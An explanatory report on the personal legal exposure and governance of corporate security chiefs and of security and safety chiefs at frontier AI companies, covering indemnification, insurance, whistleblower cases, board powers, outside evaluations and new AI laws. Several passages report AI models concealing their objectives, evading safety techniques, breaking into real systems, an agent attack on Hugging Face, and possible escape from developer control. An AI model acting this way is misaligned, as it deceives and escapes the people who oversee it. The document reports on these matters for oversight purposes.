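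Banker and Feng conclude that executives take the blame for what they control. They counted a departure as forced unless it resulted from retirement, promotion, a merger or death, so their forced departures may include some CIOs who left for better jobs. They did not study CISOs, and no comparable study of CISOs seems to exist. Neither of the two best-known cases is a simple example of scapegoating for a breach. SolarWinds promoted Brown to CISO within weeks of discovering the attack, and Uber's new chief executive fired Sullivan after learning that he had misrepresented Uber's breach.

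The risk of dismissal affects how well criminal penalties work. Suppose that a CISO who admits a breach has a 30% chance of losing the job, and that a hidden breach has a 10% chance of coming out. If it does come out, the CISO loses the job and also suffers a legal penalty. A CISO who cared only about the odds would be honest if:

*0.10 × (cost of job loss + penalty) > 0.30 × cost of job loss*

The penalty would have to be more than twice as bad as losing the job. If the company reduced the chance of dismissal after an honest report to 10%, any penalty would be enough. The calculation leaves out conscience, which most CISOs have, but it suggests that protecting honest CISOs and punishing dishonest ones work better together than either does alone.

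### Who pays for the defense

The most basic protection is indemnification, the company's promise to pay an officer's legal costs and, within limits, settlements or judgments. Many large US companies, including Uber and SolarWinds, are Delaware corporations. Delaware law lets a company indemnify an officer who acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not opposed to them. In a criminal case, the officer must also have had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful.

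The company can pay an officer's legal bills as they arrive if the officer promises to repay the money if later found not to be entitled to it. For most CISOs this matters more than reimbursement at the end of the case, because few people can fund years of litigation themselves.

For conduct since 2021, Delaware law doesn't require companies to reimburse most CISOs for their legal costs, even if they win their cases. Officers who win have a right to reimbursement only if they are on a short list, which includes the chief executive, the finance chief, the chief lawyer, the highly paid executives named in securities filings, and anyone who has agreed in writing with the company to count as an officer for this purpose.

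A company's bylaws may promise more, but often only to "officers." Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer with the title of vice president, spent years trying to make the bank pay for his defense against charges of stealing code. He lost because he couldn't show that a vice president was an officer under the bylaws. Brown was also a vice president when SolarWinds published its disputed claims. A CISO can remove this doubt with a signed agreement that names the post, requires the company to pay legal fees as they arise, and stays in force after the CISO leaves.

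For an officer who conceals a breach, such an agreement can pay for a defense but probably not for the consequences. Under Delaware law, a conviction doesn't automatically mean that an officer acted in bad faith. But an officer found by a jury to have corruptly obstructed an investigation, as Sullivan was, would probably fail the good-faith test. The company could then ask the officer to repay what it spent on the defense. Even an officer who settles with the SEC without admitting anything usually has to promise that neither the company nor an insurer will pay the fine.

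Directors and officers insurance is useful when a company refuses to pay or can't, perhaps because it is bankrupt. The policy covers only "insured persons," and many policies define these as directors and "duly elected or appointed" officers. A board formally appoints the chief executive, but a company may simply hire its CISO, who might then not qualify. Some policies cover other employees only in securities cases, which would probably have given Brown coverage. Others cover them only when they are sued alongside a director or officer, and Brown might have had no coverage under one of these because the SEC's only other defendant was the company.

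CISOs who say in a survey that they have coverage may never have read this definition. In 2024 the insurer Crum & Forster began selling a policy specifically for CISOs because ordinary policies might leave them out. A simpler solution is to ask the company's insurer to amend the existing policy with an endorsement that names the CISO as an insured person. The CISO should also check whether the policy pays for lawyers during a regulator's investigation, before anyone has filed a case.

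Most of these policies exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but often only after a court has reached a final judgment. An insurer might pay for the trial and appeal of someone who hid a breach, then stop and try to recover the money. If the company renews its policy while hiding a breach, the insurer may also argue that the application was false and refuse to pay anyone, including colleagues who knew nothing about it, unless the policy treats each person's knowledge separately.

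### Independent lawyers and written warnings

A CISO's own lawyer can give advice that the company's lawyer can't, such as whether to refuse an order or talk to a regulator. Before anything goes wrong, the CISO should get the right to choose a lawyer at the company's expense, because a company under investigation may be reluctant to hire one for someone it might later blame.

An independent lawyer could have helped Sullivan in November 2016, when he had just learned of the breach. Almost any competent one would have told him to inform the general counsel. Clark, the lawyer he did consult, was his subordinate and easy to overrule. Following legal advice in good faith can help an officer's defense, but only if the lawyer knew all the important facts. The officer also usually has to reveal what they discussed. Conversations with a lawyer lose their legal protection if the client uses the advice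 to commit or hide a crime, so a lawyer can defend someone who has already concealed a breach but can't safely help conceal it.

A dated record of warnings protects a CISO who reports a problem and is overruled. A good entry might record that on March 3 the CISO asked for $400,000 to replace a database that holds two million customers' records and lets users in with only a password, that the CIO refused, and that the chief executive accepted the risk on March 10. It should avoid dramatic language, because Brown apparently had to explain his away as exaggeration. If intruders later break into the database, the entry shows who knew about the weakness and who decided not to fix it.

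A written record can also be used against a CISO who hides a breach. Uber's incident log was useful to prosecutors because the security team had written it during the incident. Deleting such entries during an investigation could be a separate crime. A record does little to protect a CISO who privately warns the chief executive about a weakness and then tells customers that the weakness doesn't exist.

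CISOs should keep these records on the company's systems and send copies to the general counsel or the board's secretary, because they will lose access within minutes if the company fires them. Taking confidential files home gives the company a reason to sue and a way to draw attention away from the warning.

### When the company overrules the CISO

A CISO who loses an argument about risk should usually accept the decision, because companies are entitled to take risks. But if the company plans to make a false statement, break a regulator's order or hide a breach from people who have a right to know, the CISO should object in writing to the boss and the general counsel, ask to see the directors, and refuse to approve any false statement. If that fails, the CISO should consult an independent lawyer about going to the government. Resigning keeps the CISO out of whatever happens next, but it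 doesn't correct a false statement the CISO has already approved.

Peiter Zatko, a famous hacker known as Mudge, went through most of these steps at Twitter. He became its head of security in November 2020, a few months after intruders had taken over the accounts of celebrities and politicians. By his account, executives told him to give the board his first findings orally instead of in a detailed written report, and to present selective data that exaggerated Twitter's progress. This allegedly happened well before the SEC sued Brown, so companies had reasons to keep bad news off paper even without the threat of personal liability. Twitter fired Zatko in January 2022, citing poor performance, and called his account inaccurate.

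That July, Zatko sent disclosures to the SEC, the FTC and the Department of Justice. He alleged that about half of Twitter's servers ran outdated software, that far too many employees could access sensitive systems, and that the company had misled the FTC about its compliance with a 2011 order. He testified before a Senate committee in September. Elon Musk took Twitter private in October 2022. No agency appears to have brought a public case based on Zatko's disclosures.

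Zatko did well. In June 2022, Twitter agreed to pay him about $7 million over lost compensation. The settlement barred him from discussing the company publicly but let him talk to the government. In 2024 he became CIO of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Few CISOs have his reputation or that much unpaid compensation to negotiate over.

Attaullah Baig, who worked on security at Meta's WhatsApp, has had a harder time. He describes himself as WhatsApp's former head of security, but Meta says he was a low-level engineering manager with several directors above him. His lawyer gave reporters company e-mails that used the title he claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025).

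Baig says he discovered in 2021 that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data. In January 2024 he wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and its general counsel, alleging that the central security team had falsified reports. He complained to the SEC that November and told Zuckerberg in December that he had done so. He then told Meta that he had filed a retaliation complaint with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the labor agency that handles such cases. Meta fired him in February 2025, citing poor performance. Documents that Meta gave to SecurityWeek appear to show that OSHA dismissed his complaint and found no retaliation.

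Baig sued in September 2025 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of public companies who report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, another type of fraud listed in the law or a violation of an SEC rule. The law covers reports to a supervisor, but not general complaints about poor security. A report that a company has broken an FTC order is covered only if the conduct also falls into one of the listed categories.

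Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed the suit in March 2026 but let Baig try again. She found that he had not alleged enough facts to show he had reported fraud or a violation of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit*, 2026). She also found that his reports did not relate to internal accounting controls (Kim, *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*, 2026). Engelmayer had similarly distinguished security from accounting in the SolarWinds case. That distinction protects CISOs from one kind of SEC charge, but it also gives them less protection when they report weak security.

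By late October 2026 Baig was on the fourth version of his complaint, and Meta had asked the court to dismiss it permanently. According to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*, Meta argues that he still hasn't shown that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew about his reports. No court has decided whether his allegations about WhatsApp's security are true.

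Baig's difficulties suggest how a CISO should write a complaint. Suppose a company's annual report states that only employees who need customer data can see it. A memo reporting that 1,500 engineers can see the data is much more likely to protect its writer if it also quotes the annual report and explains why the sentence is false, because it then describes a possible violation of securities law and not just a security weakness. If the SEC repeals its cybersecurity disclosure rules, as the financial trade associations have asked, the CISO may have to rely on the harder claim of fraud. The CISO should send the memo to the general counsel and copy the managers who could fire the CISO, so that they can't later deny knowing about it.

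## Placing security and safety chiefs in an AI company

Most companies have one executive responsible for warning about technology risks. A company that builds the most capable AI models needs two, with different powers: a security chief to protect the models from intruders, and a safety chief to judge whether a model is fit to train or release.

### How the two jobs differ

The security chief's most important task is to guard the weights of the company's models, the billions of numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere and try to remove its safeguards. The security chief also protects customer data, as any CISO does, and research methods, which a rival could use without the weights.

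The safety chief has to consider what a model could do even if nobody steals it. Staff test whether it would help a customer make a biological weapon or break into a network, and whether it might act against the people using it. They then judge whether the safeguards are strong enough. The safety chief may recommend releasing the model, limiting it to certain customers or holding it back. Some of this work happens long before release, because a company's own staff use new models first. The August 2026 *Risk Report* from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a section on the review that comes before internal use.

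A CISO who wins an argument usually delays a new system or takes one down for repair, but a safety chief who wins can delay the company's main product. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for its share sale, describes a business plan built on using AI to speed up AI research, which Anthropic says it needs to keep up with rivals. A safety chief there may have to argue for slowing the work that investors are funding.

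The jobs also depend on each other. In the Risk Report, Anthropic lists the security of its model weights among the measures that would limit the harm from a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend). Weak security would therefore weaken the safety chief's argument that such harm would be limited. Some tasks can also lack a clear owner. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) cites the same report as showing that filters meant to catch bioweapon requests had been off for 11 months on exchanges with contractors. Designing such a filter is safety work, while checking every day that it is running looks more like security work. The length of the lapse suggests that nobody was clearly responsible for the daily checks.

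Security and safety can also conflict. A security chief wants as few people as possible to have access to the weights, while a safety chief may want to give access to more researchers and outside testers. If one executive holds both posts, or one chief reports to the other, the board may never hear about this disagreement.

### Who holds the posts

The companies say more about their committees than about their officers. They don't always announce when someone leaves, so the table gives a date for each name, and some of these people may have left their posts by December 2026.

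| Company | Security post and a recent holder | Safety post and a recent holder | Board body |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CISO: Dane Stuckey, appointed in 2024 | Head of Preparedness: Dylan Scandinaro, appointed in February 2026 | Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | CISO: Vitaly Gudanets, in the post by late 2025 | Responsible Scaling Officer: Jared Kaplan, appointed in October 2024 | Board of directors; the Long-Term Benefit Trust also receives briefings |
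| Google DeepMind | Vice president of security: John Flynn, in the post in 2025 | No single officer; internal councils, including one led by co-founder Shane Legg | Alphabet's board, whose audit committee has overseen cybersecurity |
| Meta | CISO: Guy Rosen, appointed in 2022 | No single officer named in its 2025 safety framework | Audit and risk committee for cybersecurity |
| xAI | No holder publicly identified | "Risk owners" for each danger, unnamed in its 2025 framework | None publicly identified |

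OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI do not appear to have published whom their security chiefs report to. Anthropic may have to disclose more in its first annual report, expected in 2027, which will need a cybersecurity section. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) did not need one. The annual report still won't have to say whom the CISO reports to.

**OpenAI.** Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, a group of employees reviews the test results for a new model and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The Head of Preparedness therefore supplies the evidence but doesn't make the final decision. The post has also changed hands often. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Aleksander Mądry, who first led the team, was reassigned and that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero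 Candela, then stepped down. A new head has had little time to earn the standing needed to oppose a launch.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can make the company hold back a model until the committee is satisfied, and it hears about security as well as safety. Since October 2025 it has belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends meetings of the company's own board only as an observer. This gives the committee some independence from commercial pressure. But Tech Brew, summarizing an investigation by the *New Yorker*, described OpenAI's board as full of allies of the chief executive, Sam Altman. If the directors on the committee would never oppose him, their power to stop a launch is little protection.

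The job of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is to carry out the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk. Under the 2024 version, the officer approved decisions to train or release a model, received complaints that the company had broken its own rules, and had to tell the board promptly about serious ones. The two people known to have held the post, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, are both co-founders. A co-founder is hard to ignore and even more difficult to fire, but also has a great deal of money and reputation at stake in each new model. When McCandlish was the officer, employees who didn't trust him could go to the board instead. The director handling those complaints was Daniela Amodei, the company's president and also a co-founder.

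The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. According to the S-1, the trust elects a majority of the directors, while a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has required regular briefings for the trust and allowed the trust to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These provisions are a real check, though a briefing from the company is not the same as a private conversation with the officer. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

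The officer can enforce only the commitments in the policy. In 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop development if it couldn't show that the risk was under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records an exchange in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized this change and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. The change leaves a safety chief to argue from personal judgment where they could once have pointed to a rule, though flexibility has some value when nobody knows what the next model will be able to do.

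**Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.** Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and Meta builds its models in-house, so the safety staff at both work under a board with many other concerns. xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026, is the least open of the five companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the danger from AI agents used inside AI companies in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, but METR did not list xAI as a participant.

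### What carries over from research on CISOs

AI companies have the same conflict of interest, and it is probably worse there because a chief executive who overrules a safety chief may beat a rival to market, while a CIO who overrules a CISO gets a new system sooner. Detection bias also applies, since a company that reports a failed filter looks worse than one that never checked its filters.

The statistics on large US companies do not carry over to AI companies, which are too few to produce enough breaches for comparing one reporting line with another. At the 1.3% annual rate of reported breaches that Haislip and colleagues found among large US companies, five AI companies would have about one breach every 15 years. AI companies attract more attackers, but even at ten times that rate the five would have only about two breaches every three years.

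The worst outcomes are even harder to study. Suppose a good safety chief cuts a company's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% a year to 0.1%, and that the chances at different companies are independent. Five companies with good safety chiefs would have a 95% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe (0.999⁵⁰). Five with bad ones would have a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰). Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that a company's safety chief is any good. Its board has to look at smaller signs, such as whether the tests predicted how a model later behaved, and how long a failed safeguard went unnoticed.

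IANS's advice to let business leaders decide which risks to accept also fits badly here. It makes sense when the company bears most of the loss. If a model helps somebody start an epidemic, nearly all the victims will be people who had no say in the decision. A safety chief therefore has a stronger case than a CISO for being able to stop things as well as advise.

Secrecy makes it difficult for the two chiefs to learn from others in the same job. Hospitals and banks can share information about a criminal group, but AI companies treat their training methods and many of their test results as trade secrets. A safety chief who falls out with a chief executive also has perhaps half a dozen other places to work, whereas a CISO can apply to thousands of companies. Safety chiefs therefore have more reason to fear losing their jobs, which makes protection against dismissal more important for them.

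### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from an employee discussion forum, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting that April and informed the board, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The *New York Times* revealed the intrusion in July 2024. According to the newspaper, the executives had reasoned that no customer or partner information was stolen and that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

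That reasoning follows the usual logic of breach notification, but it works poorly for a company whose most sensitive information is about its own technology. The executives' view of the hacker was also unconfirmed, and the FBI would have been better able to test it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on preventing future AI from causing serious harm. He wrote a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" against foreign spies. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he first showed it to colleagues and a few leaders, then sent it to a couple of directors after a major security incident some weeks later. He said that sending it to the directors angered the leadership, that human resources gave him a formal warning for it, and that when OpenAI fired him in 2024 he was told the memo was a major reason.

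OpenAI, which had accused him of leaking information, said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. It also disagreed with his description of its security, "notably this incident," which it said it had dealt with and reported to the board before he joined.

Aschenbrenner described an incident that occurred while he worked at OpenAI, whereas OpenAI described one from before he joined. Either one account is mistaken or there were two incidents, and the public record doesn't show which.

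The directors heard about the intrusion from management and received a harsher assessment of the company's security from an employee. A board needs a second account like this to question what executives tell it, but this one reached the directors only because the employee approached them without a recognized right to do so. If Aschenbrenner's account of the warning is accurate, his colleagues learned that writing to a director could put their jobs at risk. A security chief who had a scheduled private session with the board would not have had to take that risk.

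### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. He left after three and a half years and explained why in an essay in *The Atlantic* on October 3, 2026. Simon (2026) interviewed him for NPR a week later in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

Robinson objected to iterative deployment, OpenAI's method of releasing a product, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that their scale grows as the systems become more capable. One of his examples was an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's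 mistake from becoming a disaster. He didn't think new laws would be enough, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices and slows down when it needs to. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported that the company had recently delayed a model over safety concerns, while The News International wrote that it had canceled the model and stopped training its most advanced ones. The delay is evidence that safety concerns can stop a launch at OpenAI, but it doesn't refute Robinson, because he was arguing about problems the company finds only after a launch. Trial and error works well as long as each failure is small enough to recover from, and Robinson and OpenAI disagree about how much longer failures will stay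 that small.

Robinson was not the safety chief, and The News International's account doesn't mention any attempt to take his complaint to the directors, so his resignation is a weaker test of access to the board than Aschenbrenner's memo. It does show that the person who writes a safety report can have little power. That person may know more than anyone about a model's weak points and still have no part in deciding whether the company has left enough time to fix them. A board that reads only the finished reports may never learn that they were rushed.

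Directors can correct for this with little effort by asking the staff who wrote the report, without their managers present, which tests they would have run with another month. When senior safety staff resign, the committee should also interview them before they leave. It would be a poor sign if the directors first learned of Robinson's view from a magazine.

### What an outside check adds

An internal safety chief may have doubts that outsiders never hear. METR's recent reviews of Anthropic show what an outsider can contribute. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July. The reviewers worked only from an internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither.

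Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to do the worst damage. They put less weight on the safeguards and the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did.

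Knowing why a model is judged safe is more useful to a board than a simple approval. Strong safeguards may keep the next model safe too, but if a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous, that reason gets weaker with every improvement, and the directors should expect to need a new argument soon.

Outsiders also catch ordinary mistakes. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a "no" when it summarized whether its model could automate research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. An internal officer under pressure to publish could easily have missed the error or dismissed it as trivial.

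Anthropic widened METR's access that autumn. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that six evaluators were moving into the company and that Anthropic could no longer veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

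The first results came on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Colleagues may pressure a safety chief over whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a second opinion makes a close call harder to explain away.

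Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to reveal that it had relied on redacted material. Readers therefore know the evidence exists but can't check it, and have to trust METR's interpretation of data that METR says could plausibly be read in several ways.

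Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The last point is the strongest, since METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a launch, and Anthropic could end the arrangement. The criticism of METR's independence is weaker since the autumn reviews, which were harsher than a captured evaluator would probably write. An outside evaluator is most useful alongside a safety chief who can delay a model and a board that reads both their reports.

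### Powers for the board to fix in writing

Both chiefs should have the protections described earlier for CISOs, such as private sessions with the directors and limits on dismissal. An AI company's board should add these powers:

| Matter | Security chief | Safety chief |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | May cut off anyone's access to the weights, including an executive's, and isolate systems at once | May hold a training run, internal use or a release for up to 14 days |
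| Overruling the chief | The chief executive may restore access, with written reasons | Only the board committee may end a hold early |
| Resources | A fixed budget for protecting the weights and for hired attackers | A fixed share of computing power and a minimum testing period |
| Reports to the board | Any intrusion into research systems within 48 hours, even if no customer data is lost | The full, unedited assessment before each major decision, including tests that staff skipped |
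| Outside help | May bring in investigators and law enforcement | May bring in an evaluator whom the committee has approved |

The numbers are starting points that a company can adjust. The 14-day limit matters because a safety chief with an unlimited veto would effectively run the company, and colleagues would soon look for ways to get around the veto. A short hold gives the directors time to hear both sides. If they haven't voted when it expires, the hold should continue until they do, so that nobody can defeat it by keeping the subject off the agenda.

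The safety staff's allocation of computing power needs to be in writing because promises about it are easy to break. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control highly capable AI. The team received about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to the *New Yorker* investigation that Tech Brew summarized. Each quarter, the committee should see how much computing power the safety staff were promised and how much they used.

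Neither chief's bonus should depend on launch dates or revenue. Shares are a harder problem, since both chiefs may own stock that rises with each successful release. The board could pay new appointees mostly in cash, or make them wait several years before selling their shares. Neither measure would change much for a co-founder who already has a large stake, so the board should pair that person with a deputy who has little stock and a separate right to address the committee.

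The board should also decide who settles disputes between the two chiefs. If the safety chief wants an outside evaluator to examine a model and the security chief thinks the risk of theft is too great, the chief executive can decide, but the committee should be told of any refusal. The committee should receive every outside review unredacted, with a list of what the company removed and why.

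## Assessing the legal exposure of security and safety chiefs at AI companies

The new laws on advanced AI impose fines on companies, not on their security or safety chiefs. Chiefs face more personal risk from the older laws that prosecutors used against Joseph Sullivan and the SEC used against Timothy Brown. But the new laws still affect that risk, because they require AI companies to report and publish more about their models, and the chiefs supply most of the facts.

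### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models," which take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or escape its developer's control. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, so the security and safety chiefs both have to contribute to it. With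 each new model, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally.

Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not misstate whether they follow their framework. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

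Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A security chief might therefore have nothing to report under SB 53 if a foreign spy copied the company's best model.

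Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, and only large developers have to pay them. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The law has no penalty for officers, and the copy of the penalty section in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) shows no amendment.

SB 53 gives some chiefs more protection than before. It bars retaliation against employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, which plainly covers a safety chief and probably a security chief. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. If the report contributed to a dismissal, the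 company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports made through it with officers and directors every quarter.

Attaullah Baig had trouble with his suit against Meta because he had to connect weak security to securities fraud. Under California's SB 53, a safety chief who reports that the company skipped tests promised in its framework doesn't have to make that connection. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. Employees who don't qualify have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also doesn't protect taking a complaint to a journalist.

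California may soon go further. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). He had also signed two laws on outside assessment, one creating a framework for organizations that verify the safety of AI models and the other a registry of AI auditors. On November 18, the state published recommendations, which are not yet law, to widen incident reporting, require independent testing and let officials order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

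### New York, Illinois and federal pre-emption

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and its amendments on March 27, 2026, and it will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers will have to publish risk frameworks and follow them, as in California. The deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's. Hochul's office announced that developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred.

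The amended act gives the New York Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The department already makes the CISOs of financial firms sign annual compliance filings. If it required safety chiefs to sign similar filings, a false assurance would be much easier to trace to one person.

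Illinois passed a third law in July 2026, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. Unlike the others, it requires outside audits, starting in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

Federal law could override all three. On December 11, 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order doesn't cancel any state law; that would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. A House draft from June would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override state laws, but it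 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Congress doesn't appear to have passed either, so companies still have to comply with SB 53.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, since August 2, 2025. The European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk." Developers of models that pose such risk have the strictest duties. They must test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's separate rules for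 high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, but not these duties.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code sets much clearer deadlines than SB 53. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The code also asks companies to specify who owns each systemic risk and who oversees that person's work, which would make it easier to establish what a safety chief was responsible for.

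| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Who pays | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Company | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | Company | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million, as Hochul's office announced |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Company | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
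| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Company | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The maximum European fine for a company with $40 billion in revenue is $1.2 billion, which is enough to make a chief executive take a safety chief's warning about compliance seriously. The American fines may be too small to have that effect.

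### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Securities fraud law already covered its private share sales, but the company must now file regular public reports and has far more investors who could sue.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found that risks took up about 94 pages of Anthropic's roughly 300-page filing for its share sale. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. Anthropic warned that misaligned behavior inside the company could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls." It also said that its models had become better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline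 as a result."

Such stark warnings make it harder for investors to claim that Anthropic hid the general danger. Similar warnings by SolarWinds weakened the SEC's claim that the company had hidden its risks. But a general warning doesn't excuse a false statement about a particular test or safeguard, and it may itself mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Before it filed, Anthropic had published accounts of its models breaking into real systems, so investors would struggle to claim that it had concealed those incidents.

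The two chiefs supply facts for many documents that other people sign:

| Document | Who signs or certifies it | What the chiefs supply |
|---|---|---|
| Registration statement for the share sale | The chief executive, finance chief, chief accounting officer and a majority of the directors | Evidence for the claims about security and model risks |
| Annual report, the first expected in 2027 | The same people sign; the chief executive and finance chief also certify it | The account of how the company manages cybersecurity; changes in model risks |
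| Quarterly reports | Finance or accounting chief and an authorized officer sign; the chief executive and finance chief certify | News of incidents and new risks |
| Notice of a material cybersecurity incident | An authorized officer | What the intruder reached, and the likely damage |
| Safety frameworks and risk reports | Securities law requires no signature | Most of the content |

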